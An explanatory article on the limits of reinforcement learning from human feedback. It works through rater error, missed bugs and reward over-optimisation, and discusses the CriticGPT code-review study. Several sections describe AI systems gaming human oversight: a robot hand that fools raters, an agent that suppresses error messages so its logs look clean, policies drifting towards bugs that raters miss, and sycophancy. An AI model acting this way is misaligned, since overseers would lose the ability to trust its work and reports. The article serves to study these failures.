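# Why human feedback fails on hard tasks: rater error, time pressure and missed bugs in reinforcement learning from human feedback

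## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is helpful or a program is well made. The modern form goes back to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. RLHF can reward only what the people judging the outputs notice. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described this problem early, in a survey of what can go wrong between a person's opinion of an output and the finished model. Better practice could reduce some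 of the faults it lists, but the paper calls others fundamental, meaning that fully fixing them would require a method that is no longer RLHF.

### From comparisons to a reward

The procedure starts with a language model that already follows instructions. Developers give it a prompt, such as a request for a function that removes duplicate rows from a table, and have it produce two or more outputs. A person called a rater (many papers say annotator, labeller or contractor) reads the outputs and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes rating screens with up to eight grades of preference between two answers, but training often keeps only which answer the rater preferred.

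Developers then use the labels to fit a reward model. This is usually another copy of the language model, altered so that it outputs a single number where the original would output text. The number is the reward. To connect rewards with labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If output A has reward $r_A$ and output B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

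$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and the formula gives A a probability of 0.75. Scores of 12.0 and 10.9 would give the same answer, since only the difference counts.

To fit the reward model to the raters' labels, the training procedure computes a penalty for each pair, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if the rater chose B. The procedure adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over all the labels. If raters choose outputs like A over outputs like B three times in four, the average penalty is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of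 3, about 1.1. The difference in reward therefore reflects only how often raters preferred one kind of output to the other. Suppose that A's function silently fails on an empty table, while B's function is correct but has no comments. If three in four raters prefer A, A gets the higher reward despite the bug, because the formula has no term for whether the code is correct.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, now called the policy. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Casper and colleagues report that language models often learn to produce nonsense without this penalty. According to Lambert, InstructGPT,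 the 2022 OpenAI model whose method became a template for later work, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Developers can then repeat the cycle with fresh labels on the new policy's outputs.

### What the reward measures

Three quantities are easily confused. True correctness is whether the output is right, as a full set of tests or experts with no time limit would show. The rater's judgement is what one person concluded in the time available. The reward model's prediction is an estimate of what raters would conclude. The policy learns from this prediction, so true correctness affects its training only as far as the raters detected it.

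Getting a reward model to predict raters' judgements more accurately is an ordinary engineering problem. Developers can test the model on labels held back from training and collect more where it does badly. This test does not reveal the raters' own errors, because the held-back labels contain the same mistakes as the rest. Casper and colleagues point out that developers typically evaluate a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results, so a fault that raters could not see during training is likely to go unseen during testing too.

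An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues (2020), which the same survey describes, shows a policy exploiting this gap. Raters watched flat images of a robot hand whose task was to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment. The policy learned to move the hand between the raters' viewpoint and the object without reaching the object. The raters were not careless, but they could not tell this from a real grasp because the images lacked the information needed for a correct label. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task better.

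Raters also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. Casper and colleagues collect figures from three well-known RLHF projects, in which raters agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. If one rater likes a short answer and another likes a thorough one, neither is wrong. But a rater who approves a sorting function that drops the last item has made an error that running the function would reveal. The label looks the same in both cases. Standard reward modelling treats all disagreement as noise around a single shared preference, so the majority wins on matters of fact as well as taste, even when the minority includes the one person who ran the code. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative. A label that favours one of two wrong programs may therefore be accurate.

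The effect of rater errors on the reward depends on their pattern. Random errors, such as those from losing concentration or clicking the wrong button, are unrelated to the features of the output. Suppose careful raters would choose the better of two outputs 75% of the time, and one label in five is flipped at random. The better output now wins 65% of the time and the reward gap shrinks from 1.1 to about 0.6, but the order stays the same, and with enough labels the reward model will recover it. Systematic errors favour some kind of output whenever it appears. If raters tend to approve code with confident comments, the reward model learns to score such code higher, and more labels from the same raters only strengthen the bias. Lambert lists several known biases of this sort, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery.

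Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. Casper and colleagues, however, expect human feedback to be biased in unknown ways where oversight is difficult. Both views could be right if bias grows with task difficulty, but Lambert's rule is drawn from preference data in general, so it doesn't establish whether this happens in code review.

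### Whether judging is easier than producing

RLHF depends on the assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. Someone who could not write a good speech can often pick the better of two. Lambert considers this one of the main reasons preference data works so well. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) traces the assumption to a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, and warns that if it fails, setting suitable supervision targets becomes a problem in itself.

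The assumption that checking is easier than writing is doubtful for a long program. The programmer needs only one way to make the program work, but a reviewer who approves it has to be confident that no reasonable input breaks it. If the reviewer overlooks even one input that does, the approval is a false positive. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) goes further and argues that checking is becoming the harder problem for coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit code with little supervision. These systems can now generate complex solutions without much trouble, but checking them reliably is difficult, partly because people who ask for software often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

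Specialist questions also weaken the assumption, because a rater who does not know the field cannot check an answer's claims and has to judge it by its tone, its structure and how plausible it sounds. Casper and colleagues cite Bowman and colleagues (2022), who built tasks on which non-experts struggled to grade answers accurately, and Perry and colleagues (2022), who found that people missed security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants had introduced. Such bugs are subtle because the program runs and does what the user asked until somebody attacks it.

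Time pressure contributes to these failures, but raters also miss errors without it. In another study cited in the same survey, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave people unlimited time to find errors in machine-written summaries, and they still missed over half of the critical ones. Casper and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. They say better management could reduce the mistakes of raters who rush, tire, or cut corners because they are paid per example. They class as fundamental the inability to judge hard tasks and the fact that an output can mislead its rater. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. In a real rating job it may be impossible to make, since a rater who has ten minutes cannot find a defect that takes an hour to find.

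One reply is to ask the model to explain its answer. According to *Large Language Model Alignment*, the assumption holds up when users also want explanations, because an explanation is often easier to evaluate than to create. Explanations should help with honest errors, but they are less reassuring once training has rewarded them for persuading raters. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this confidence can earn better ratings.

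### What people still judge

In 2022 every stage of the recipe relied on human judgement. Human judgement now has a smaller role in post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming, developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the result of the check, such as whether a program passes its tests, is the reward. Where no such check exists, another model often does the rating, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

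According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written example answers. For preference labels, academic studies get comparable results from AI and human raters, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Company documents are consistent with this but give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that crowd workers help through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists synthetic data from the company's own models and data from vendors and experienced professionals, but has no separate entry for preference labels. The balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

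A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rubrics as a middle ground between simple checkable rewards and preference rankings, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) traces their spread to tasks that have no checkable answer. Experts write some rubrics, and language models draft many others. A model usually does the grading, so any expert judgement goes into choosing the criteria.

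Tests and AI graders make errors too. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a set of programming exercises whose tests let some wrong programs through. The error is systematic because the tests accept the same wrong programs every time. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite fault in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents, where 55% of the tasks examined had a test that rejects correct fixes. AI judges made that assessment, so the figure depends on their accuracy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with weak AI graders, the training reward kept rising while scores from a reference panel levelled off.

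In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical, legal and financial tasks with a range of AI graders, and had stronger models score the results. The graders that agreed most with the stronger models did not always train the best model. In one medical comparison, the model trained with the higher-agreement grader scored 0.37, while the one trained with a lower-agreement grader scored 0.46. Very weak graders could still do harm, and one of them left the smallest model well below where it had started. These results are good evidence that making a grader more accurate does not always improve the trained model. They are weaker evidence about which errors are dangerous, because Plesner and colleagues did not examine how different kinds of error affected outcomes, and an overall agreement score mixes random slips with systematic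 errors.

People also audit the automatic graders, though usually on a small scale. Two human experts checked 50 verdicts from the main reference model that Plesner and colleagues used, and found no errors. *The Verification Horizon* describes expert review as faithful to what users want and hard to fool, but impossible to scale. The paper also presents an automatic judge built to screen coding tasks for bad tests. The judge's best version reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 81 out of 100 against human annotations of whether a task's tests match its instructions. Because the annotations served as the answer key, a mismatch that the judge caught and the annotators missed would count as the judge's error.

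## What a missed bug does to the reward: a worked calculation

RLHF will still favour correct code when raters miss some bugs, as long as they find enough of them. A short calculation shows roughly how many they need to find. The figures below are invented for illustration unless they come from a named study.

### The detection threshold

Suppose a rater compares two programs. One is correct, and the other has a bug but looks better, perhaps because it has tidier formatting and more confident comments. Let $d$ be the chance that the rater finds the bug. A rater who finds it chooses the correct program. A rater who misses it has only appearance to go on, and chooses the correct program with probability $s$. Overall, the correct program wins with probability

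$$q = d + (1-d)s$$

In this example, $s$ is 0.35, so raters who miss the bug choose the buggy program about two times in three. If raters have an even chance of finding the bug ($d$ = 0.5), $q$ is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 0.675. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap that best fits these labels is the natural logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, or 0.73 in favour of the correct program. If $d$ is 0.3, $q$ drops to 0.545 and the gap to 0.18. If $d$ is 0.2, meaning one rater in five finds the bug, $q$ is 0.48 and the gap is −0.08, so the reward model scores the buggy program higher.

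The turning point comes where $q$ equals one half. Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{0.5 - s}{1 - s}$$

or about 0.23 when $s$ is 0.35. If raters find the bug less often than this, the reward favours the buggy program. The threshold moves with $s$. If only one in five of the raters who miss the bug choose the correct program, raters have to find the bug 37.5% of the time. If appearance favours neither program, $s$ is 0.5 and the threshold is zero, so any detection at all tips the reward towards correct code. A missed bug therefore reverses the reward only when something else about the buggy program attracts raters.

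Two of these assumptions favor the raters: that they never mistakenly see a bug in correct code, and that they always prefer the correct program once they find the bug in the other. If one in ten of those who found the bug still preferred the buggy program, the threshold would rise from 0.23 to 0.27.

Training can enlarge the effect of a gap as small as −0.08. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of the reinforcement learning step, in which the trained policy's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours higher reward. With this gap, a policy that starts out equally likely to write either program ends up writing the buggy one 69% of the time when $\beta$ is 10, and 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 50.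 Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, so real training follows this pattern only roughly.

### Random errors and extra votes

Random errors shrink the reward gap but keep the order. If one label in five flips, the correct program's share of wins falls from 0.675 to 0.605. In general, if a fraction $f$ of labels flip, with $f$ below one half, the distance between $q$ and one half is multiplied by $1-2f$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model only needs to get this order right, so developers can tolerate some shrinkage. But random flips also preserve a wrong order. At a detection rate of 0.2, they move the correct program's share from 0.48 to 0.488, so it still loses most comparisons.

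| Chance of finding the bug | Correct program wins | Reward gap | Wins after 20% random flips | Wins by majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.73 | 0.605 | 0.87 |
| 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 | 0.527 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | −0.08 | 0.488 | 0.45 |

A common remedy for unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority label. With nine independent raters, this raises a 0.545 chance of a correct label to about 0.61 but lowers a 0.48 chance to about 0.45. With 99 raters, the figures would be roughly 0.82 and 0.35. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the general rule that the average of $m$ independent labels is an unbiased estimate of what the whole population of raters prefers, with variance proportional to $1/m$. Extra votes therefore make the majority label more likely to match that preference, even when the preference is wrong. If 52% of raters would choose the buggy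 program, training on nine-vote majorities would widen the reward gap from −0.08 to about −0.20.

The nine-rater figures also assume that each rater has a separate chance of finding the bug, but detection probably depends a good deal on the bug itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides labelling error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and the noise of the occasion, and notes that even skilled, attentive annotators make mistakes on difficult items. Suppose that, out of every ten bugs, all raters find the same three and none finds the other seven. A single rater still chooses the correct program 54.5% of the time. A majority of nine chooses it only 42% of the time, because the vote mostly goes to the better-looking program when nobody finds the bug. Majority voting therefore favours the buggy program overall, even though single labels favour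 the correct one.

Outsiders can rarely check whether raters voted independently. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), public preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the rater. Some evidence suggests that even erratic labels lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency was systematic in two RLHF datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those were value judgements, however, and errors about code may follow a different pattern.

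Nine raters could do better by talking to each other than by taking a majority vote. If each has an independent 20% chance of finding the bug, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them finds it and could show it to the others. A vote usually loses that information because the one or two raters who find the bug can be outvoted.

### Whether people prefer wrong answers that look good

The calculation gives a bad result only if $s$ is below one half. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence on this. The researchers instructed several language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid the instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers for errors. They also checked a subset themselves, as a stand-in for experts. With no instruction about tone, crowdworkers marked 4.3% of answers as factually wrong, and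 the researchers marked 20.3%. For assertive answers, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2%, while the researchers' rose to 24.6%. For cautious answers, the crowdworkers marked 7.1% as wrong and the researchers 12.5%.

Dividing the crowdworkers' figure by the researchers' gives a rough upper limit on the detection rate: about 21% for ordinary answers, 9% for assertive ones and 57% for cautious ones. The limit is rough because the two groups did not check exactly the same answers. An assertive tone seems to have lowered $d$ and may also have lowered $s$. A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers for overall quality, and these scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether the tone raised the scores or whether good answers just seemed more assertive. They tested news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides rather than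 code.

Later work comes closer to a figure for $s$. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, analysed 2,500 examples from the training data of several well-known reward models. When only one of two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The answer without a list won the other 34.5% of the time, close to the 0.35 in the calculation. But this comparison does not hold quality constant, and a well-organised answer may also be a better one. The preference for technical jargon was weaker, at 54.4%.

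Bharadwaj and colleagues also took reward models trained on this data and tested them on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. When that feature was jargon or vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. A reward model can therefore rely on appearance more heavily than its raters did, so the effective value of $s$ during training may be lower than any value estimated from a survey of raters.

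Citations offer another test, because they look like evidence whether or not they support the claim. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from AI systems with web search. They checked the citations in some 800 of the conversations and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are correlations, so something else about heavily cited answers may have attracted voters.

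Other groups of raters were more careful. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, people clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and the bias towards long answers was less than half as strong as in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people rated answers lower when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. A reader can spot this mismatch without opening any sources, so it is much easier to find than an irrelevant citation.

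For code, the nearest evidence concerns AI judges. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) paired a correct solution to each of 310 competition-level programming problems with a GPT-4 program that failed. AI judges that did not run the code chose the correct solution 26% to 42% of the time. Since $q$ is never smaller than $s$ in the formula, $s$ was below one half for these judges, whatever their detection rate. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges favoured text resembling their own. When the judges could run the code, they chose correctly just over 70% of the time.

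People did better in another test in the same paper. The researchers had one model write two long factual answers, then inserted errors into one. Excluding ties, three annotators preferred the accurate answer 77% of the time. If style favoured neither answer, so that $s$ was about 0.5, this result implies a detection rate of about 54%. Both tests fit the calculation, but neither measures $s$ for people reviewing code.

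### How training selects for hidden bugs

So far the two programs have stayed the same, but training also changes which programs the policy writes. This can make raters less accurate even if their skill doesn't change. Suppose a policy writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct, 20 have visible bugs that raters always catch, and 20 have hidden bugs that raters never catch. Raters approve the 60 correct programs and the 20 with hidden bugs, 80 in total. They therefore approve 20 of the 40 incorrect programs, a false positive rate of 50%.

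Only visible bugs lose reward, so training reduces them. Suppose half of the programs with visible bugs turn into correct ones and the other half into programs with hidden bugs. The policy now writes 70 correct programs, up from 60, and 30 with hidden bugs. Raters approve all 100, up from 80, so the false positive rate is 100%. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because a correct program and one with a hidden bug earn the same reward. Which of them replaces a program with a visible bug depends on which one training reaches more easily.

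The false positive rate can be misleading, though. If all 20 programs with visible bugs had become correct, correctness would have reached 80, but the false positive rate would still have been 100%, because only programs with hidden bugs would be left. The number of wrong programs that raters approve is more informative. It stays at 20 in the good outcome, rises to 30 in the mixed one, and would reach 40 if every visible bug became a hidden one.

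Another safeguard is to compare raters only on problems that the policy gets wrong both before and after training. In the good outcome, the false positive rate on those problems is 100% both times. In the mixed outcome, it rises from 67% to 100%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison in an experiment where approval rose and correctness barely changed.

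Shapira and colleagues prove that when training optimises only weakly for reward, an unwanted behaviour spreads if it earns more reward on average than the alternative. When training optimises strongly, the highest-scoring outputs count for more, so a behaviour with a lower average reward can spread if a few instances of it score very well. Strong training could therefore favour the few bugs that raters miss, even if raters catch most bugs, so that buggy programs score worse than correct ones on average.

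Shapira and colleagues ran experiments on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

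### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater reading a program can at least see the code that contains the bug, but much of an AI agent's work happens out of sight, and the rater may see only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) extends the theory of RLHF to this situation. In its model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened, based on what is visible, and tends to prefer the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats the resulting labels as judgements of what really happened, and so trains the policy to look good to the rater.

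In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs graphics software on a user's computer. It can run the installation normally, so that any error appears in the log, or add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log has no message about the software, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. Suppose the rater values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −8 and no attempt at 0. A rater who assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure then values a log with no message at $-8p$. When the installation fails, hiding the error therefore earns a higher reward than showing it if $p$ is below 0.625, even though the rater considers a hidden failure worse. In simulations of this example, the agent switched from hiding errors to installing normally exactly where their theory predicted.

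Making raters more suspicious only partly solves the problem. In another example, a successful installation prints nothing to the log by default, and the agent can choose to print a long record showing that the installation worked. The user would rather not have the record, but a rater who takes the lack of output as a sign that the agent skipped the installation will reward the agent for printing it.

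Lang and colleagues call the hiding of failures deceptive inflation because the rater overestimates the result, though "deceptive" does not imply intent here. They call the wasteful display overjustification because the agent gives up real value to avoid an underestimate. Suppose the policy that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. They prove that the best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that unlimited comparisons come from a single rater with stable values, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

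If developers knew exactly what raters believed, they could correct for it. This correction led to the best policy in three of four test cases, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers could not tell from the labels how much the rater minded the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) makes the approach less demanding by describing a rater's belief as a list of features and their strengths, but some ambiguity can remain.

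All these tests used simulated raters in very small environments. Code reviewers usually have the whole program in front of them, so the theory covers their mistakes only if a line they did not read or understand counts as one they did not see.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect reward

A reward model is also an imperfect copy of the judgements it learned from. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained heavily to score well on such a copy. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. Both scores rose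 at first, but after a certain point the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure $D$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

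$$R(D) = D(\alpha - \beta \log D)$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ reflects the early gains and $\beta$ reflects how quickly they fade (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one used earlier for the strength of training). The score peaks at $D = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so training could go further before the score began to fall. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work did not establish an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

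In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall for methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model.

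Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reward models giving inaccurate scores to outputs unlike any in their training data. For example, a reward model might learn from moderately long answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Simple random noise would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher reward always raises expected quality, though by less than the reward suggests. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real.

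This experiment leaves out rater error because its gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the experiment's main limitation and mention labellers who choose options that only appear to match what they want. If human raters replaced the gold model, the gold score would be their approval, and a larger reward model trained on more labels would predict that approval more accurately. It would also favour the buggy program more reliably in cases where raters with an $s$ of 0.35 find the bug less than 23% of the time.

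## Contract programmers reviewing ChatGPT's code

The calculation above depends on how often real raters find bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) came about as close as any public study to measuring this for the people who trained ChatGPT. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, had contractors from the ChatGPT rating pool review programs that ChatGPT had written. They compared these reviews with those of CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that served as a critic, which is a model that writes comments on the errors in another model's output.

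### The reviewers and the bugs

The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline items, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. They declined only 4% of items, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken. A short deadline or a lack of tools is therefore unlikely to explain most of the bugs they missed.

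The programs came from OpenAI's RLHF data. McAleese and colleagues kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python, and cut each one down to its largest block of code. Most were short, and the altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or a few dozen lines.

Contractors made the first test set, Human Inserted Bugs, by adding subtle bugs to ChatGPT's code and then describing each one as if they had caught it in review. In one example, ChatGPT's function returned `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which makes n separate empty lists. The altered version returned `[[]] * n`, which makes one empty list and refers to it n times. Both print the same result, but in the altered version, adding an item to any list adds it to all of them. Contractors also had access to a critic and instructions to check that it missed each new bug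 in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

The second set, Human Detected Bugs, contains natural errors from ChatGPT answers. An earlier rater had given each answer a low score and clearly described the problem. These bugs are less severe on average than the inserted ones and easier to find. The set also cannot be used to estimate how many bugs raters miss altogether, because a rater had already found every bug in it.

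The inserted bugs avoid this problem, since the researchers knew about each bug whether or not a reviewer noticed it. The choice of bugs may even have put the models at a disadvantage, because contractors favoured bugs that a model had missed. But people wrote these bugs on request, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs are quite different from the errors models make naturally.

### What the reviewers missed

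Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues chart the catch rates without giving exact figures, but another of their charts suggests that the models caught very roughly 70% to 80% of the bugs. When contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The researchers add that some programmers could surely have beaten the models, since their finding concerns the experienced contractors whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT.

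After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the shortfall, starting with the one they thought mattered most. First, the reviews were short despite the fifty minutes, and contractors working alone made fewer comments than those with a model's help. Second, many tasks needed knowledge the contractors lacked, for instance of a particular Python library. Third, some of the inserted bugs were hard to spot. This ranking is the researchers' judgement, since they ran no experiment that varied one factor at a time.

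The first reason leaves some doubt about what the study measured. A reviewer who describes one problem and stops writing may have noticed others and could still have given the program a low rating, in which case the written reviews understate how much raters detect. But if the reviewer stopped reading at the first problem, they would miss a worse one further down, and their rating would be less accurate too. The study scored written comments, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

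The paper's main example shows how easily a reasonable check can miss a bug. The task, from the security study by Perry and colleagues, is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program converts the requested path to an absolute path, then checks whether the result starts with the characters `/safedir`.

| Requested path | Program's decision | Correct decision |
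|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/report.txt` | open | open |
| `/etc/passwd` | refuse | refuse |
| `/safedir/../etc/passwd` | refuse | refuse |
| `/safedir_private/keys.txt` | open | refuse |
| `/safedir/shortcut`, a symbolic link to `/etc/passwd` | open | refuse |

A reviewer who tried the first three paths would see the correct result each time. The third looks like an attack, and the program blocks it because the conversion removes the `..` step. The program wrongly allows the fourth because `/safedir_private` begins with `/safedir`, although it is a different directory. To find this bug by testing, the reviewer has to think of trying a directory with a similar name, and a reviewer who thinks of that has nearly found the bug already.

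CriticGPT identified both weaknesses and recommended the function `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. Using it would block the fourth path but not the fifth, because the program's conversion does not follow symbolic links. CriticGPT also listed the program's read-only file mode and error messages as problems, and McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious these were. A rater with this critique would have learned about a real security hole, but would still have had to decide which comments mattered.

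### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also looked for errors in OpenAI's existing labels. They had CriticGPT critique a large subset of the ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique and gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

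The two percentages describe different groups of answers, so the fourfold difference does not mean that critiques made people four times better at finding errors. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% comes from re-rating without that filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CriticGPT flags 250 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If contractors downgrade 60 of the flagged answers, the rate is 24%. If a second group re-rates all 1,000 without help and also downgrades 60, the rate is 6%, although both groups have found the same number of bad answers. The published results do not include the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it was below a quarter, the audit found fewer bad answers per thousand than plain re-rating would have, though with much less reading.

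The critiques may also have influenced the contractors' judgement, since people tend to defer to machine suggestions. A better test would have had two groups rate the same flagged answers, one with the critiques and one without. Even so, the audit found hundreds of answers that one rater had called flawless and another considered substantially worse after seeing a critique that pointed to a specific fault. It does not give the overall error rate of the "flawless" labels, because nobody reviewed the answers that CriticGPT did not flag.

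### How OpenAI trained the critic

The idea of giving raters a critic came from earlier OpenAI work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models on human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The researchers also had writers produce summaries with important but subtle flaws. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people spotted the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it.

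An improvement of this size could reverse a reward, since it crosses the 37.5% detection threshold from an example in the previous section. But people were evaluating summaries, which took them about ten minutes, and OpenAI conceded that the task was not difficult for them.

McAleese and colleagues moved to harder material and trained their critic with RLHF. This is circular, because contractors who miss bugs will also struggle to judge whether a critique has found them. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug to check against.

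The inserted bugs were useful for training as well as testing. After adding a bug, a contractor ranked three model-written critiques along with their own description of the bug. They could easily tell which critiques had caught the bug because they had put it there. The researchers then used the rankings to train the critic by the usual RLHF steps. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automatic evaluations. A naive extrapolation suggests that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as the trained critic.

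The last step was a search over 28 partial and complete critiques of each program. The procedure repeatedly made the model quote a passage of code and comment on it, and finally chose the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

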